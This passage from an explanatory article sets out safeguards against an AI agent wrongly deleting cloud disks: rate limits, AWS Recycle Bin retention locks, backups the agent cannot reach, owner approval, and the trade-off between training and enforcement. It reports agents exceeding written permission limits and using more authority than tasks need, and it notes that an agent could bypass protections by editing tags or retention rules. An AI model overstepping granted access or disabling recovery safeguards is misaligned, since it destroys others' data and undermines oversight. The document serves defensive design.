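Rate limits give people time to react, which limits on scope and session length can't do. At 5 deletions a second, the agent deletes all 8 test disks in less than 2 seconds. If the forwarding program lets through only one deletion a minute, deleting all 8 takes 8 minutes, and a company that can cut off an agent in 4 minutes loses at most 4 disks after the fault begins. For tasks with few deletions, the added delay hardly matters.

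A quota limits how many disks the agent can delete, but not which ones. An agent with a quota of three deletions can still delete disk 5.

### Delayed deletion

Since nobody can prevent every wrong deletion, the company should make deletion reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay does this, and AWS has a similar feature called Recycle Bin. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) says the feature has covered disks since November 20, 2025. The company sets a retention period, during which anyone with the right permission can restore a deleted disk. The disk comes back with its labels and everything written to it before the deletion, whereas a backup would lack any changes made after it was taken. AWS's *Recover deleted EBS volumes, EBS snapshots, and EBS-backed AMIs with Recycle Bin* warns that deletion becomes permanent when the period ends.

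The agent must not be able to bypass the delay. AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin* explains that the company can define exclusion tags, which keep tagged disks out of the bin. An agent that can edit tags could therefore tag a disk and then delete it for good, and one that can edit the retention rule could switch off the protection altogether.

AWS's *Create a Recycle Bin retention rule* describes a lock that prevents changes to a retention rule until someone unlocks it and waits a set number of days. AWS doesn't allow this lock on a region-wide rule that has exclusion tags, so the safest choice is a locked region-wide rule with no exclusions.

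Someone also needs permission to restore the disk. By default, users can't work with disks in the bin, according to AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* (2026). The company should give Dana this permission and test it on a disposable disk. Otherwise, she may discover that she can't restore a disk while its retention period is running out.

The retention period has to be longer than it takes someone to notice the loss. If the agent deletes disk 5 at 5 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour retention period ends on Sunday afternoon, before the colleague is back at work. A 7-day period covers a weekend but not a two-week vacation. It also doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites the data on a disk instead of deleting the disk, or that copies the data elsewhere.

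### Backups that the agent cannot reach

Backups cover longer absences and overwritten data if they survive whatever happened to the original. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the ordinary backups were lost with the database. The agent's role should therefore have no permission to delete backups or change how long the company keeps them, and keeping copies in a separate account is safer still.

AWS can also lock a backup store, which it calls a vault, in one of two modes. According to AWS, anyone with one particular permission can remove a governance-mode lock at any time, so this mode helps only if the agent can't obtain that permission. A company can remove a compliance-mode lock only during a grace period, which AWS says lasts at least 72 hours. After that, nobody can remove the lock, and AWS refuses any request to delete a backup before its retention period ends, even from the root user.

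If the company backs up the wrong data to a vault whose lock nobody can remove, it has to pay to store that data until the retention period ends. An agent with permission to create backups in such a vault could also fill it with copies that nobody can delete, so that permission needs a quota. A long compliance lock suits the 32 production disks better than the test disks, for which a few days of ordinary backups are probably enough.

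### A second approver

A second person should decide on steps that remain irreversible, such as sending money or private data outside the company, or removing the protection on deleted disks. OpenAI suggests looking at the worst outcome an agent can complete before someone else has to make an independent decision. Without safeguards, the worst the disk agent can do is permanently delete 8 disks. If deleted disks stay in the bin and the agent can't change the retention rule, its deletions can at worst make 8 disks unavailable until someone restores them.

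The company then needs a person's approval only for emptying the bin early or changing the rule, not for every deletion. Such requests should be rare, which matters because people who see many prompts tend to approve them without much thought. In keeping with AC-5, the person who asks for such a step should not approve it. OpenAI also recommends showing the approver the effect of the action and the resource concerned, not just the name of a familiar service.

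For disk 5, who approves the deletion matters more than how many people approve it. Dana and her manager could both study the list of 8 disks and approve it, because neither knows that the colleague needs disk 5. The agent should instead ask each disk's owner, which it can do if every disk is labeled with its owner's name. A program can then block the deletion of each disk until its owner agrees. The rule also needs someone to decide for owners who have left the company.

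### Disk 5 on a Friday evening

Suppose the colleague connects disk 5 to a server only while running tests, and ran none this week. The usage records therefore show 8 unused disks. At 5 p.m. on Friday, the agent deletes them in random order, and the colleague looks for disk 5 at 9 a.m. on Monday. The table shows what each safeguard achieves if it is the company's only one besides the 8-disk limit.

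| Safeguard | What happens to disk 5 |
|---|---|
| None | Lost for good |
| Review after three deletions | Deleted before the review with a probability of 3 in 8, and otherwise saved if the reviewer knows about it |
| One deletion a minute | Lost, unless someone notices on Friday evening |
| 48-hour delay | Lost on Sunday at 5 p.m. |
| 7-day delay | Restored on Monday with all its data |
| Backup from Thursday night, out of the agent's reach | Restored on Monday without Friday's changes |
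| Approval by Dana | Lost, because she sees the same records as the agent |
| Approval by the disk's owner | Not deleted |

The 7-day delay offers the most benefit for the effort, since it takes one rule to set up and doesn't depend on anyone's attention on Friday. Asking the owners first also prevents the interruption on Monday, but a 20-minute task may then take days because of the wait for replies. A company with many test disks might ask only the owners of disks that are hard to recreate.

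### Train the agent or only restrict it?

All of these safeguards work whatever the agent's intentions or abilities, so some security engineers would ignore the agent's behavior and put all their effort into enforcement. Li and colleagues give the main argument for this. In their second test, models that had read a document stating what the skill allowed still exceeded those limits about half the time. A cloud policy applies whether or not the model treats a written limit as binding.

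In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to finish tasks without exceeding the authority each one needed. On their own tasks, the share it completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. On ToolPrivBench, whose tasks were not used in training, the rate at which it used more authority than needed barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. After further training on 400 tasks, half of them written in the style of ToolPrivBench, that rate fell to 38.1%, and adding an instruction about privilege lowered it to 26.7%. The model learned to limit its authority mainly on tasks like those it had trained on. Tu and Tu say that training does not replace permission checks.

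However, enforcement alone can't determine whether the agent deletes disk 4 or disk 5. The cloud permits both deletions, and a rule that forbade both would stop the task. Unless a person checks every step, choosing well among permitted actions depends entirely on the agent's judgment. An agent with better judgment is also more likely to ask when it isn't sure, and Dana has to restore disks less often. In the ClashBench cases, an agent that had reported the conflict and let the user choose would have done no harm.

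Informing the agent is worth doing in any case, because notes and an instruction take little effort to add and don't weaken enforcement. Training is harder to justify for a company that would have to do it itself, but model developers can spread the cost over all their customers.

The danger lies in treating a better agent as a reason for wider permissions. Suppose 2% of an agent's runs end with the deletion of every disk it can reach. With a role that covers 8 disks, the expected loss is

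0.02 × 8 = 0.16 disks per run

If training halves the failure rate and the company, reassured, widens the role to all 40 disks, the expected loss becomes

0.01 × 40 = 0.4 disks per run

Although the agent is now twice as reliable, the company loses two and a half times as much, including production disks that the narrow role would have protected completely.
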